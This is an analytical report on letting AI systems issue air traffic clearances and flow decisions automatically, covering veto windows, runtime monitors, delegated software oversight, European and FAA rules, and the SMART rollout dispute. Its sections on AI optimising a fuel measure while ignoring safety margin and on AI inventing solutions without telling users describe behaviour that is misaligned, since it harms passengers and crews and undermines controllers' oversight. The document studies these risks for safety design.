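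In its 2024 guidance, the federation also objects to moving controllers from control to monitoring. It argues that people bring an adaptability that automation lacks, and that designers should use technology to strengthen human abilities. IFATCA complains that developers often consult controllers only at the simulator or validation stage, after making the main choices. It represents a profession whose jobs are at stake, and it lists job losses among its concerns, but the experiments with failing aids support its main point about takeovers.

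The policy is harder to defend where it rules out automatic decisions altogether. Controllers also miss conflicts, and Metzger and Parasuraman found that they performed better with a reliable aid. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, conflict detection worsened as traffic increased, but the decline was statistically significant only when they had no automated help with routine tasks. Eight people are too few to show that the help removed the decline, but the result also suggests that automation helps controllers detect conflicts.

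Both sets of findings fit together in a simple comparison. Suppose that an unaided controller misses 2 conflicts in 100. With an aid, the controller resolves every conflict the aid reports but misses half of those it does not. The aid then reduces the total number of misses if

share the aid misses × share of those the controller also misses < share an unaided controller misses

An aid that misses 2 conflicts in 100 reduces the total number missed from 2 to 1, even though the controller has become much worse at finding conflicts alone. An aid that misses 5 in 100 raises the total to 2.5. A provider that rejects the aid with the lower miss rate because controllers rely on it too much would accept twice as many missed conflicts.

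The gain can disappear if the provider uses it to accept more traffic. Raising a sector's limit from 12 aircraft to 18 increases the number of aircraft pairs from 66 to 153. If conflicts increase in proportion, the better aid would leave about 2.3 missed conflicts for every 2 that an unaided controller missed at the old limit.

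## What can go wrong when AI decisions are carried out automatically

When the system sends clearances automatically, the controller has at most a short time to cancel one first. The protection this gives depends on how quickly the clearance reaches the aircraft and takes effect.

### From the AI's output to the aircraft

Suppose two jets are flying straight toward each other at the same level, each at 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so from 37 miles apart they reach the 5-mile minimum separation in two minutes. An AI detects the conflict and sends one of them a data-link instruction to climb 1,000 feet. The durations in this table are illustrative.

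| Stage | Duration | Time since detection | Distance apart | What can still stop the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses a clearance and a separate program checks it | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 35.7 miles | The checker rejects it |
| Message reaches the cockpit | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 33 miles | The controller tells the crew by radio to disregard it |
| Crew reads and accepts it | 25 seconds | 40 seconds | 26.3 miles | The crew refuses, or the controller calls |
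| Crew sets the new level and the climb begins | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 23.7 miles | The controller calls |
| Aircraft gains 1,000 feet | 30 seconds | 80 seconds | 15.7 miles | Only another clearance or a safety net |

The aircraft are safely separated 40 seconds before they would have come too close. But if the clearance had been wrong, the best chance to stop it would have passed after five seconds. Nobody can recall a data-link message after it is sent, so the controller would have to reach the crew by radio, possibly on a busy frequency.

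Pilots can catch only some unsafe clearances. They can tell whether their aircraft can reach the assigned level and whether there is a storm ahead, but they see little of the surrounding traffic. When they accept a clearance, they confirm that they received it and can fly it, not that it will keep them clear of other aircraft.

Computers on the ground can check whether an aircraft is following its clearance. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a set of slides by Hendrickx on the control centre's plans, lists several such checks. After sending a new level, the system would compare it with the level the crew selected, which the aircraft transmits. After a route change, it would compare the new route with the flight path predicted by the aircraft's own computer. These checks can reveal a level that the crew entered wrongly, but not a bad clearance that the crew follows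 correctly.

When an aircraft does not do what the software ordered, someone also has to work out why. In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) reports an unplanned example from simulations with controllers from Maastricht. An aircraft under automated control did not start a climb that the software had ordered, and a yellow warning appeared beside it on the display. Most controllers seemed surprised and could not tell at once whether the software, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

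### How long a veto window can be

A veto window is the time a controller has to cancel an AI's decision after the AI announces it and before it is carried out. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known 1978 scale of automation includes this arrangement at level 6 of 10, where the computer chooses an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". At level 7, the computer acts first and reports afterwards.

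In the example, the window can last at most 40 seconds, because the other stages take 80 of the 120 seconds available. The supervising controller in the earlier takeover example needed 70 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. An alert for each pending clearance might cut the noticing time from 40 seconds to 3, and the total to 33. But in the earlier example of a busy sector, there is a clearance every 25 seconds, so a controller who took 33 seconds over each would fall steadily behind, even with nothing else to do.

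Earlier detection allows a longer window:

| Warning before separation is lost | Distance between head-on aircraft | Longest veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute 20 seconds | 26 miles | None |
| 2 minutes | 37 miles | 40 seconds |
| 2 minutes 30 seconds | 45 miles | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 85 miles | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 133 miles | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

Predictions become less certain further ahead, so an AI that acts eight minutes early will issue more unnecessary clearances than one that acts two minutes early.

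A veto also leaves the original conflict unresolved. If the controller cancels the climb at the last moment of a 40-second window, 75 seconds remain to resolve it. Instructing a replacement climb by radio takes about 50 seconds, including the readback and the pilot's response, so the controller has about 25 seconds to choose one.

Waiting for a veto also leaves less time to deal with a crew that does not answer. If the controller has to instruct the climb by radio, they must start speaking within 70 seconds of detection for the aircraft to complete it in time. By then, the crew has had the message for 55 seconds if there is no veto window, but only 15 seconds if there is a 40-second window. After only 15 seconds, the controller cannot know whether the pilots are busy or about to accept.

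These drawbacks apply to urgent clearances. If an offer of a shorter route waits five minutes, the aircraft only flies a few extra miles. A veto window therefore works best for routine decisions, which are the least likely to need a veto. For urgent decisions, a safety case should rely on it only slightly.

### One bad clearance, and the same one many times

An AI clears an aircraft to climb from 35,000 to 37,000 feet, through the level of an oncoming jet at 36,000. The two are 37 miles apart when the message goes out. If the aircraft starts climbing 45 seconds later at 2,000 feet a minute, it reaches 37,000 feet while they are still 9 miles apart. But if the pilots are busy and take 25 seconds longer to accept, the aircraft is only at 36,667 feet when the distance falls to 5 miles, and the two lose separation.

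The clearance was unsafe because it depended on a quick reply, and no controller saw it in advance. Because of cases like this one, the error limit in the example risk budget is a hundred times stricter for automatic implementation. The AI could reduce the risk by stating a time by which the aircraft must reach its new level, so that a crew that answers late knows to refuse.

Software that issues a dangerous clearance will repeat the error wherever the same conditions arise, whereas a controller usually makes it once. Suppose a faulty update causes the AI to issue dangerous clearances to 2.5 percent of flights in 20 sectors, each handling 72 flights an hour. That would be 36 dangerous clearances in the first hour. A limit of one error per million flight hours would allow about 21 a year across all of Europe's traffic.

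An AI could therefore stay within its limit for years and then exceed a year's allowance in one night. If the provider had installed the update in a single sector first, the AI would have issued about two dangerous clearances in that hour. The provider could also have the system stop sending clearances automatically once controllers have corrected a set number of similar ones.

### Conflicts that move to another place

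A clearance can resolve a conflict in one sector and cause another in the next. If an AI turns an aircraft 20 degrees to avoid traffic and leaves it on that heading for ten minutes, the aircraft ends up 27 miles off its route. It may then enter the neighbouring sector, where the controller does not expect it.

Control centres limit such surprises through letters of agreement, which fix the points and levels at which flights pass from one unit to another. The software in de Rooij's simulations caused conflicts because it did not follow these letters. Many agreements exist only as ordinary documents, which developers must convert into a form that software can use. Hendrickx lists this conversion among the advanced requirements for Maastricht's ARGOS system. The initial requirements include keeping flights within the centre's area and producing stable solutions. Stability matters because two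 neighbouring AIs could keep changing the same flight's level in reaction to each other's plans.

Contradictory instructions can arise even within a sector. Suppose two aircraft are flying toward each other at 35,000 feet, one directed by a controller and the other by an AI. The controller clears the first to 36,000 feet by radio, while the AI sends the second to 36,000 feet by data link. Either clearance alone would have resolved the conflict, but together they recreate it 1,000 feet higher. The crews cannot easily spot this, because the data-link message is not spoken on their shared radio frequency. In the Überlingen collision, a crew received opposite orders from a controller and from its own collision-avoidance system.

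One way to prevent this is to give each conflict a single owner. In de Rooij's first experiment, the controller had to resolve every conflict between a human-controlled and an automated flight. One controller missed such a conflict because the automated aircraft emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). In a later experiment, the software flagged the mixed conflicts it would not resolve, and the controllers welcomed this. De Rooij recommends that the software resolve straightforward mixed conflicts, but that controllers be able to claim any conflict they want to handle.

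### Optimising a measure that leaves something out

Airlines save fuel when aircraft stay high for longer, so an AI might reasonably aim to start each descent as late as it can. An arriving aircraft at 36,000 feet that must leave the sector at 26,000 feet needs five minutes to descend at 2,000 feet a minute. If the AI sends the clearance at the last workable moment and the crew starts down a minute late, the aircraft reaches the sector boundary 2,000 feet too high, perhaps at a level where the next controller has other traffic.

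A fuel target does not require the AI to keep a minute in reserve, and the AI scores best when it keeps none. The risk is real, because de Rooij's software descended aircraft as late as possible and the initial requirements for ARGOS call for the same. De Rooij's participants particularly missed information about where the software planned to begin each descent. Without that information, they could not tell whether a descent was planned for later or had been omitted.

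Developers can make the reserve a firm condition that no fuel saving can override. In Hendrickx's example, ARGOS must keep aircraft 5 miles apart now, but its plans must show a separation of 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. For two aircraft on the same track, the extra 3 miles at eight minutes would absorb an error of about 22 knots in their predicted speed difference. Developers would have to measure prediction errors to determine whether that is enough for climbing aircraft, whose speeds are harder to predict.

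### Responsibility for a clearance that nobody stopped

Suppose an AI announces a clearance for an aircraft, a controller busy with two others does not veto it within 40 seconds, and the aircraft loses separation from another. The controller could have cancelled the clearance, but the service provider chose the length of the window and the amount of traffic, and the developer built the system that made the decision. Each can argue that someone else should have prevented the loss of separation.

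According to a legal study for ARGOS that Hendrickx describes, liability is likely to shift from individual operators towards organisations and producers. The grounds would also shift from negligence, where a court asks whether someone was careless, to defectiveness, where it asks whether the product was faulty. That is fairer to a controller who did not make the decision, but defectiveness is hard to apply to a learned component. If the regulator accepted that a network would be wrong in one case in 200, a single such error does not obviously make it defective.

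In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking each applicant who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Expecting a person to veto a decision within 40 seconds would often be unrealistic in those conditions.

### When flow decisions take effect automatically

Flow decisions leave more time for a veto than clearances do, but their errors spread more widely, and people respond to a flow plan before anyone has judged whether it is good. The numbers in the following cases are invented.

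Suppose three crowded sectors each have a planning AI, and each AI reroutes four flights through a fourth sector with room for six. Each plan would work on its own, but together they send twelve flights into the fourth sector. A central program could prevent this by reserving space in the fourth sector before any plan takes effect.

An AI can also distribute delays unfairly. If it minimises total delay, it counts 12 flights delayed by 5 minutes and 2 flights delayed by 30 as equal, since both add up to an hour. Short flights from nearby airports are the easiest to hold, because long-haul flights are already in the air when the forecast becomes reliable. The same regional airline could therefore lose half an hour every morning while the overall figures look excellent. A cap on the delay per flight would prevent this, and a monthly count of delays for each airline would expose it.

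Airlines may also upset the plan by reacting to it. If 46 flights are due in a sector that can take 40, the AI delays some of them. Ten airlines then each refile one flight through a neighbouring sector, which had 34 flights and the same limit. This leaves 36 flights due in the first sector and 44 in the second, so the AI lifts the first restriction and imposes one on the second, and the airlines start to move back. This cycle can occur even if every count was correct when the AI used it. Keeping each restriction in place for a minimum time would slow the cycle, as would forecasting how airlines will respond. But a forecast based on recorded traffic would reflect how airlines responded to human planners, and they may behave differently towards an AI that revises its plan every few minutes.

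Cancelling a bad flow decision does not undo all its effects. Passengers who waited 30 minutes at the gate do not get the time back, and their crew may have run out of permitted duty hours.

### The case for acting without approval

The clearest advantage of carrying out AI decisions automatically is speed. If a controller takes 33 seconds to approve the climb in the opening example, the aircraft reaches its new level after 113 seconds instead of 80, only 7 seconds before separation would have been lost. If approval takes 45 seconds, even a correct clearance comes too late. Requiring approval is meant to prevent accidents, but it can cause one when a conflict appears suddenly.

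Software also applies the same rules at four in the morning as at noon. It therefore tends to repeat its mistakes, but engineers who find and correct a fault can remove it from every sector more quickly than they could correct the habits of 300 controllers.

Reducing controllers' routine work matters to service providers because they are short of staff and traffic is growing. De Rooij cites a EUROCONTROL forecast that European flights will rise from 10.1 million in 2023 to 12.2 million in 2030. Hendrickx expects automation to let controllers handle more traffic with less stress, concentrate on complex situations and spend more time training in simulators. But the evidence on vigilance suggests that less routine work can also make people slower to notice a failure, so the extra simulator time would need to be planned from the start.

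Aviation already accepts automatic orders from onboard collision avoidance systems, and on some airliners the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. This shows that a machine can take priority over a controller when time is short and everyone knows the rule. But these systems only order last-minute climbs and descents, and two equipped aircraft coordinate so that they do not both climb. An AI that plans ten minutes ahead for 18 aircraft can go wrong in far more ways, and it will issue thousands of clearances for every collision-avoidance order. The precedent supports automating a small, well-tested emergency function better than automating the control of ordinary traffic.

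### NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept

The Advanced Airspace Concept, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, goes further and makes automation responsible for separation. Ground software predicts conflicts up to about 15 minutes ahead. A program called the Autoresolver then finds a new trajectory, which the system can send to the aircraft by data link. A separate ground function protects against conflicts at shorter range, and onboard collision avoidance remains the last safeguard.

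Controllers would handle changing weather, traffic flows and unusual events. They would also take over separation for an aircraft that lost its data link or had an onboard fault. The Autoresolver is a conventional algorithm that does not learn from data, so the concept is evidence about automatic implementation rather than about machine learning.

Fifteen minutes before a conflict, even head-on jets would be 245 miles apart. With the durations in the earlier example, a controller could have more than 13 minutes to veto a resolution. But the controller would spend much of that time on clearances for conflicts that might never happen, because wind and climb rates can change a good deal over such a distance.

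NASA researchers have tested the Autoresolver in fast simulations with normal and increased traffic. They later extended it to the spacing of arrivals, and in simulation it separated and sequenced aircraft bound for the Dallas–Fort Worth area. These results show that software can find workable trajectories in dense traffic, but not that controllers could take over the same traffic if the software stopped. Because the concept is meant for more traffic than people can separate by hand, it depends heavily on its backup layer, which would still need position data and a working link to the aircraft.

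### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre has chosen to move towards full automation gradually, by automating simple flights completely, leaving complex ones to controllers, and automating more flights over time. Hendrickx contrasts this with automating one function after another for all flights, which would leave controllers supervising a machine that does most of the work. De Rooij compares Maastricht's approach with self-driving taxis that operate without a driver, but only in certain districts.

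De Rooij describes three planned modes for ARGOS:

| Mode | ARGOS | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes a plan for every flight and sends approved clearances by data link | Approves, rejects or asks for changes, and handles flights without data link by radio |
| 2 | Controls the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Controls all other flights and can take back any flight from ARGOS |
| 3 | Controls all flights and gives an alert when one is outside its limits | Monitors on request, or takes back the flight and returns the system to mode 2 |

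Mode 1 requires approval, while modes 2 and 3 implement decisions automatically. In Hendrickx's slides, machine learning models trained in advance would predict climb rates and speeds from factors such as aircraft type, operator and temperature. These predictions could affect an automatic clearance even if the program that chooses the clearance does no learning itself.

Two related display aids are in service. In 2020, Maastricht began colouring occupied flight levels in the menus that controllers use to enter clearances. In 2024, it added a display showing which combinations of level and heading will stay free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both leave the decision to the controller. EUROCONTROL still describes ARGOS itself as a future system, so its automatic modes have no operational record.

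The closest results come from Delft University of Technology, where researchers tested the same idea with their own simulator and software. In de Rooij's first experiment, six Maastricht controllers each handled a 95-minute scenario with 104 flights and chose which flights to delegate to the software. They mostly ignored the suggested split. They often kept an aircraft until it had finished a difficult climb or descent before handing it over, and sometimes took one back only to give it a direct route, which the software could not do. After some initial scepticism, they said they trusted the software a great deal.

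In the final experiment, de Rooij assigned half the flights to automation and half to controllers. One version divided the flights by traffic flow, and the other kept flights that would interact under the same control. Controllers preferred the second version, which produced slightly shorter routes and fewer conflicts between automated and manually controlled flights. They also spent less time looking at automated flights in that version.

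These results are useful for deciding how to divide traffic, but they provide little evidence about safety when something fails. De Rooij left automation failures out of the research and simulated neither weather nor pilot requests. In the first experiment, the simulated pilots also carried out every clearance instantly, which removes most of the timeline above. Looking less at automated flights is efficient when the software works, but controllers could then take longer to notice when it fails.

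Verkade (2026), in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, tested an algorithm that assigned complex flights to the controller and simple ones to the automation. It did so consistently in simulations with recorded traffic. But when two professional controllers tried it, they reassigned many flights between themselves and the automation, and had little trust in either the algorithm or the automation. Two controllers are too few to settle the matter, but their reaction suggests that a division of flights that looks sensible on paper may not suit the controller who has to work with it.

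### Conditions for letting an AI act

The proposals at Maastricht and Delft suggest that a provider should begin with a limited class of flights. De Rooij asked 15 controllers to rate the complexity of 36 individual flights, and they reliably agreed on the simplest and the most complex ones. Aircraft that shared levels with a flight and came within 10 miles of it often added to its complexity, so a provider could start with cruising flights that have no such aircraft nearby. When the classification is uncertain, the flight should go to the controller, because handling a simple flight takes a controller little effort, while leaving a complex one to the AI may have much worse consequences. The system should also reclassify flights when conditions change, such as when a thunderstorm closes the planned route.

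Another condition is that people can reverse the action before it does harm. Some actions are harder to reverse than they look:

| Automatic action | Possible harm if wrong | Chance to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter route with no traffic nearby | Aircraft reaches the next sector early | Several minutes |
| Change of radio frequency | Crew leaves the channel on which the controller could correct it | Data link, or a call on the emergency frequency |
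| Climb through another aircraft's level | Loss of separation within two minutes | Mainly before the aircraft leaves its level |
| Delay at the gate | Missed connections | None for the time already lost |

Frequency changes are a good example because they seem trivial. Maastricht already transfers some flights by data link, which is one reason to have the ground check Hendrickx lists for frequency changes.

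A service provider can define reversibility as a measurable rule. The supervising controller in the earlier example needed 90 seconds to notice an error without an alert and get the pilot to respond, and a 1,000-foot climb takes another 30 seconds. In those two minutes, two jets flying head-on get 32 miles closer. The provider would therefore allow an automatic clearance only if it never put such jets at the same level less than 37 miles apart, even if the crew answered late or not at all.

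A clearance needs independent checks both before it is sent and while the aircraft carries it out. According to de Rooij, the ARGOS project envisions a separate monitoring system for this. Like the checker described earlier, this system should not rely on the AI's own climb predictions.

Authority can then grow in stages. A system might first make proposals, later act on simple flights, and return to proposals if its errors increase. The latest European plan for air traffic management, which de Rooij summarises, has a similar safeguard at its second-highest level of automation. At that level, the system acts silently within a defined scope and requests supervision outside it, and any human intervention moves it down a level.

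However, a good record at one stage is only limited evidence that the system will be safe at the next. In a sector with 144 clearances an hour, nine days of proposals without a dangerous error would show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. But with 12 aircraft in the sector, the limit of one error per million flight hours equals one error in 12 million clearances. Staged authority can uncover common faults easily, but the provider still needs the other barriers to protect against rare ones.

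### Remote and delegated oversight

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's Proposed Issue 03 introduces two ways to oversee Level 3 systems when nobody watches each decision. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

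Remote oversight would suit a quiet night sector if alerts came early enough. The person who receives an alert has not been following the traffic, so they may need much longer to understand it than the 20 seconds allowed for a supervising controller. If they needed two minutes, an alert two minutes before a loss of separation would leave no time to act. The AI would have to keep aircraft safe in the meantime without further instructions, and the provider would have to show that someone always answers alerts. The AI would still send no alert if it made an error with high confidence.

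Delegated oversight, in which software oversees the AI, avoids the wait for a person. In air traffic control, the overseeing system might block a clearance, substitute a simpler one or stop the AI and close the sector to new traffic. It could watch every flight without getting tired. But it would need much the same evidence as any other safety barrier, including proof that it does not fail together with the AI. It is also hard to see how software alone can provide *human* oversight. It would be more convincing if people set the overseeing system's limits, reviewed its interventions and kept the power to suspend the whole operation, even though they could not stop each clearance.

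EASA has said that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without workable alerts, training, override and recovery. By that standard, a remote supervisor with a good alarm and five minutes to act may provide better oversight than a controller at the desk who has 40 seconds to veto a decision.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI such authority, saying in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". It warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and it includes air traffic control among the areas that need full certification. These comments concern EASA's November 2025 proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, not Issue 03, but they apply equally to Level 3.

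It also warns that an AI may stop answering when it nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or invent a solution without telling the user. Either would be serious for a flight crew. Pilots who accept a clearance by data link generally assume that someone with a view of the whole sector has considered it, and they see too little of the traffic to make that judgement themselves. If controllers no longer approve clearances, pilots have a strong case for being told which ones came from an AI and how to reach a person quickly.

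Taken literally, the association's position would rule out any AI that makes its own decisions, even one that only offers aircraft shortcuts on a quiet night. That seems too strict for actions that people can easily reverse. The association ties its warning about operational authority to the technology's current maturity, so its position could change as the technology improves. Its caution is well founded for urgent clearances in busy traffic, because the controller's veto comes too late to help and the crew cannot see the conflict.

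## Who approves the system, orders a fallback and restores service

If a clearance that nobody vetoed leads to a loss of separation, the controller, the service provider and the developer can each blame one of the others. The provider can settle much of that dispute in advance by naming who makes each decision over the system's life. The table shows one workable allocation. The law fixes some of these assignments, and the provider must choose the rest.

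| Decision | Who decides | Who supplies the evidence | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the system for service | The provider's chief executive, plus the regulator if it reviews the change | The supplier, the provider's engineers and the controllers who took part in trials | The regulator examines the first version but not the tenth |
| Setting the traffic limit | The provider's head of operations | Supervisors and flow staff, from rehearsals | The limit stays the same after sector closures become slower |
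| Switching the AI off | Each controller for their own sector, and the supervisor for the whole room | Runtime monitors and the duty engineer | The supervisor leaves the AI on to avoid delays |
| Returning it to service | The supervisor, after an engineer has released it | The engineer, the supplier and, after a wrong output, an independent reviewer | Staff restart it before anyone knows what went wrong |
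| Updating the model | The provider's head of engineering | The supplier | The supplier treats retraining as routine maintenance |
| Reporting an incident | Whoever saw it tells the provider, and the provider tells the regulator | The provider and the supplier, from recordings | The controller corrects the error and nobody records it |

### Updates that change the AI's behaviour

Suppose a supplier retrains a climb-rate model and its average error falls from 200 feet a minute to 180, but the error for one aircraft type that makes up 2 percent of flights rises from 200 to 600. The supplier could truthfully report an improvement, but a provider that installed the update on that basis would make conflicts involving that aircraft type harder to detect.

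A provider can look for such changes by running both versions on live traffic for a day, with only the old one in use, and examining every case in which they choose different clearances. A sector with 144 clearances an hour has about 3,500 in a day. If the versions differ on 2 percent of them, an experienced controller has about 70 pairs to compare. A day is too short to reveal rare changes, so the provider would also have to repeat the original tests and break the results down by aircraft type.

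A new data source or setting can affect safety even when the model and its code stay the same. A new weather feed can alter every prediction. If a provider changes a setting so that clearances go out without approval, the permitted error rate in the example risk budget falls a hundredfold. Suppliers can also alter cloud-based software without visiting the control centre. The contract should therefore forbid any change to the model, its settings or its data sources until the provider's head of engineering has released it in writing. It should also require the supplier to keep the previous version ready and to report faults that other customers find.

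### Pressure to keep traffic moving

Suppose an alarm sounds at five in the afternoon in the sector that handles 108 flights an hour with AI and 72 without. If the supervisor switches the AI off for two hours, a total of 72 flights will have to wait or take another route, and the airlines will ask why. Leaving it on will probably cause no harm, because 71 percent of alarms are false at the medium monitor setting.

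With a written trigger, the person under pressure doesn't have to make this decision. The AI is switched off when the condition occurs, and the supervisor doesn't have to defend the delay. Controllers also need authority to switch the AI off in their own sector without asking permission. But that authority is of little use to a controller who still has 18 aircraft and more on the way, so switching the AI off should also signal neighbouring sectors to stop sending traffic.

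Controllers need staff, equipment and traffic limits that only the service provider can supply, as the Überlingen collision shows. The president of the US controllers' union therefore went too far when he said, after the November ground stop, that "when the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do" (Hurt, 2026, *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*).

### Errors that nobody reports

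Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 already requires controllers, engineers and providers to report serious occurrences. A person has 72 hours to report an event, and the organisation then has 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. The regulation also protects people who report their own honest mistakes.

These rules work best for visible events such as a loss of separation. If an AI proposes a dangerous clearance and the controller rejects it, the aircraft stay apart and the rules may not require a report. The provider should ask for a short one anyway. If the AI makes one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, a sector averaging ten aircraft around the clock will have about nine a year, so the reports would add little paperwork. If a sector's controllers file no reports, the AI may be better than expected, or they may be missing its errors. The provider can check by inserting errors into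 simulator training without warning and seeing whether the controllers catch them.

### European rules: what is binding and what is draft

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has applied since January 2020 and covers changes to air traffic services whether or not they involve AI. A provider that wants to introduce an AI conflict resolver notifies its competent authority, usually the national regulator, and assesses the safety of the change. The authority then decides whether to review that assessment, based on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the safety argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. If the authority reviews it, the provider has to wait for approval. Otherwise the provider can start using the resolver once its own assessment is complete.

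A first AI resolver would almost certainly qualify for review on both grounds. The fifth retraining of the same model might not, because it is more familiar, but it could still introduce a new error. Regulators also approve the procedures by which a provider manages changes, so they could insist that those procedures require review of certain model updates every time. The regulation covers people and procedures as well as equipment, so the provider also has to assess changes that leave the software alone, such as removing the controller's approval.

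The conflict resolver may also need approval as a product. Since 2023, European rules have required an EASA certificate for equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft, with transitional arrangements for existing systems. The certificate would cover the resolver itself, while the provider's assessment would cover its use at a given centre, with that centre's traffic and staff.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. This requirement applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, including those on air traffic management. Until the Commission adopts those rules,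 Article 14 influences what EASA drafts but does not itself set requirements for control centres.

EASA is preparing the rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework, guidance on complying with it, and changes to the rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to make those changes. It matters more to control centres because EASA intends to amend the rules on ground equipment and controllers' licences, as well as Regulation 2017/373. New licensing rules could, for example, set how much manual practice a controller needs to supervise an AI.

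In September 2026, EASA listed the first proposal among its recent work, but not a second. Under the terms of reference, the rulemaking is also based on the 2024 guidance, which covers AI only up to Level 2, so rules for an unattended night sector may take longer.

| Text | Status | Latest date | What it means for an AI in air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding | Applied since January 2020 | The provider assesses each change, and the authority may review it |
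| Regulation 376/2014 | Binding | Applied since November 2015 | Staff and providers report serious occurrences |
| AI Act | Binding, but mostly indirect for air traffic control | In force since 1 August 2024 | Future aviation rules must take account of its requirements, including human oversight |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Published 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| Second proposal | Planned | 2026 | Changes to the rules for providers, equipment and licences |
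| Guidance, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, and not binding when final | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | Extends EASA's objectives to Level 3 |

Even without final AI rules, a provider is responsible for showing that any change is safe. But there is no agreed way to show this for a learned component, so two national authorities could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions. EASA suggests that authorities decide early what expertise, documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and that they hold non-binding technical talks with developers before an application. A provider also needs audit access written into its contract with the supplier, because otherwise the supplier could withhold evidence that the provider has to show the regulator.

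### How the FAA approves a change

The FAA both regulates and operates air traffic control in the United States. Its Air Traffic Organization, which runs the service, assesses changes under a safety management system. A panel describes the change, identifies hazards, analyses and ranks their risks, and decides how to control them. Managers then sign a safety risk management document and accept the remaining risk. A major new system also needs an in-service decision, the FAA's formal permission to use it operationally.

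A separate FAA office oversees the Air Traffic Organization, but both answer to the same administrator. Europe requires at least a functional separation between provider and regulator. The American arrangement can work for routine changes in which the leadership has no stake. It is under more strain when the administrator and the Secretary of Transportation have publicly promised a launch, which makes outside reviewers and published evidence more important.

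The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a regulation, and it does not specify how many test hours a conflict resolver needs. It separates learned AI, which developers freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it.

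Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, which classifies AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. They must test such AI before use, obtain an independently reviewed impact assessment and train the operators. An agency that considers a system not to be high-impact, or waives one of these steps, must record its reasons in writing.

### SMART: contract and launch

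SMART, the planning tool now in use across the United States, is the clearest current case of a dispute over who should approve an AI and on what evidence. In June 2026, the FAA awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to a start-up called Air Space Intelligence. The FAA's announcement of 22 June, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes two products. Flow Management Data and Services is to become the core system of the national command centre. SMART is an enhancement within it that predicts congestion and proposes changes to schedules and routes, mostly before aircraft depart.

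SMART is a flow management tool. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. Specialists near Washington study the system's output and forward proposals to the command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. According to Ryan, managers at each facility decide whether to use them. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, also says that the human operators make the decisions.

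The FAA launched SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) reported that it started in a limited mode and that the FAA planned to expand it gradually over several months. The heads of four large airlines praised it in the FAA's announcement. Three days earlier, however, Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026) had cited a Politico report that airlines could not find out whether they could opt out.

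### SMART: the objections in Congress

Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned that controllers had no part in designing the system and received no training before it was adopted. He wanted controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests before it was used. A collision near the same airport had killed 67 people in January 2025, which made the issue more sensitive.

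The FAA replied that its staff review every recommendation, that local managers can decline them, and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's worries.

It did not ease all of them. Beyer was among more than two dozen lawmakers who then asked the FAA to pause SMART, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. Their letter of 9 October, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, is useful well beyond this case as a list of what a regulator should ask. The lawmakers wanted to know:

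- whether the FAA made an in-service decision, who made it, and whether political leaders chose the launch date;
- whether anyone completed and signed a safety risk management document, and whether the FAA skipped or shortened any review;
- which AI models SMART uses, and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage;
- whether the FAA treats it as high-impact AI;
- whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and who records the override;
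- what would count as success in the evaluation.

Controllers remain responsible for separation but do not choose how much traffic arrives. If a local manager accepts a plan that sends three more flights into a busy sector, the controller has to separate them. The controller therefore needs a quick way to refuse the extra traffic.

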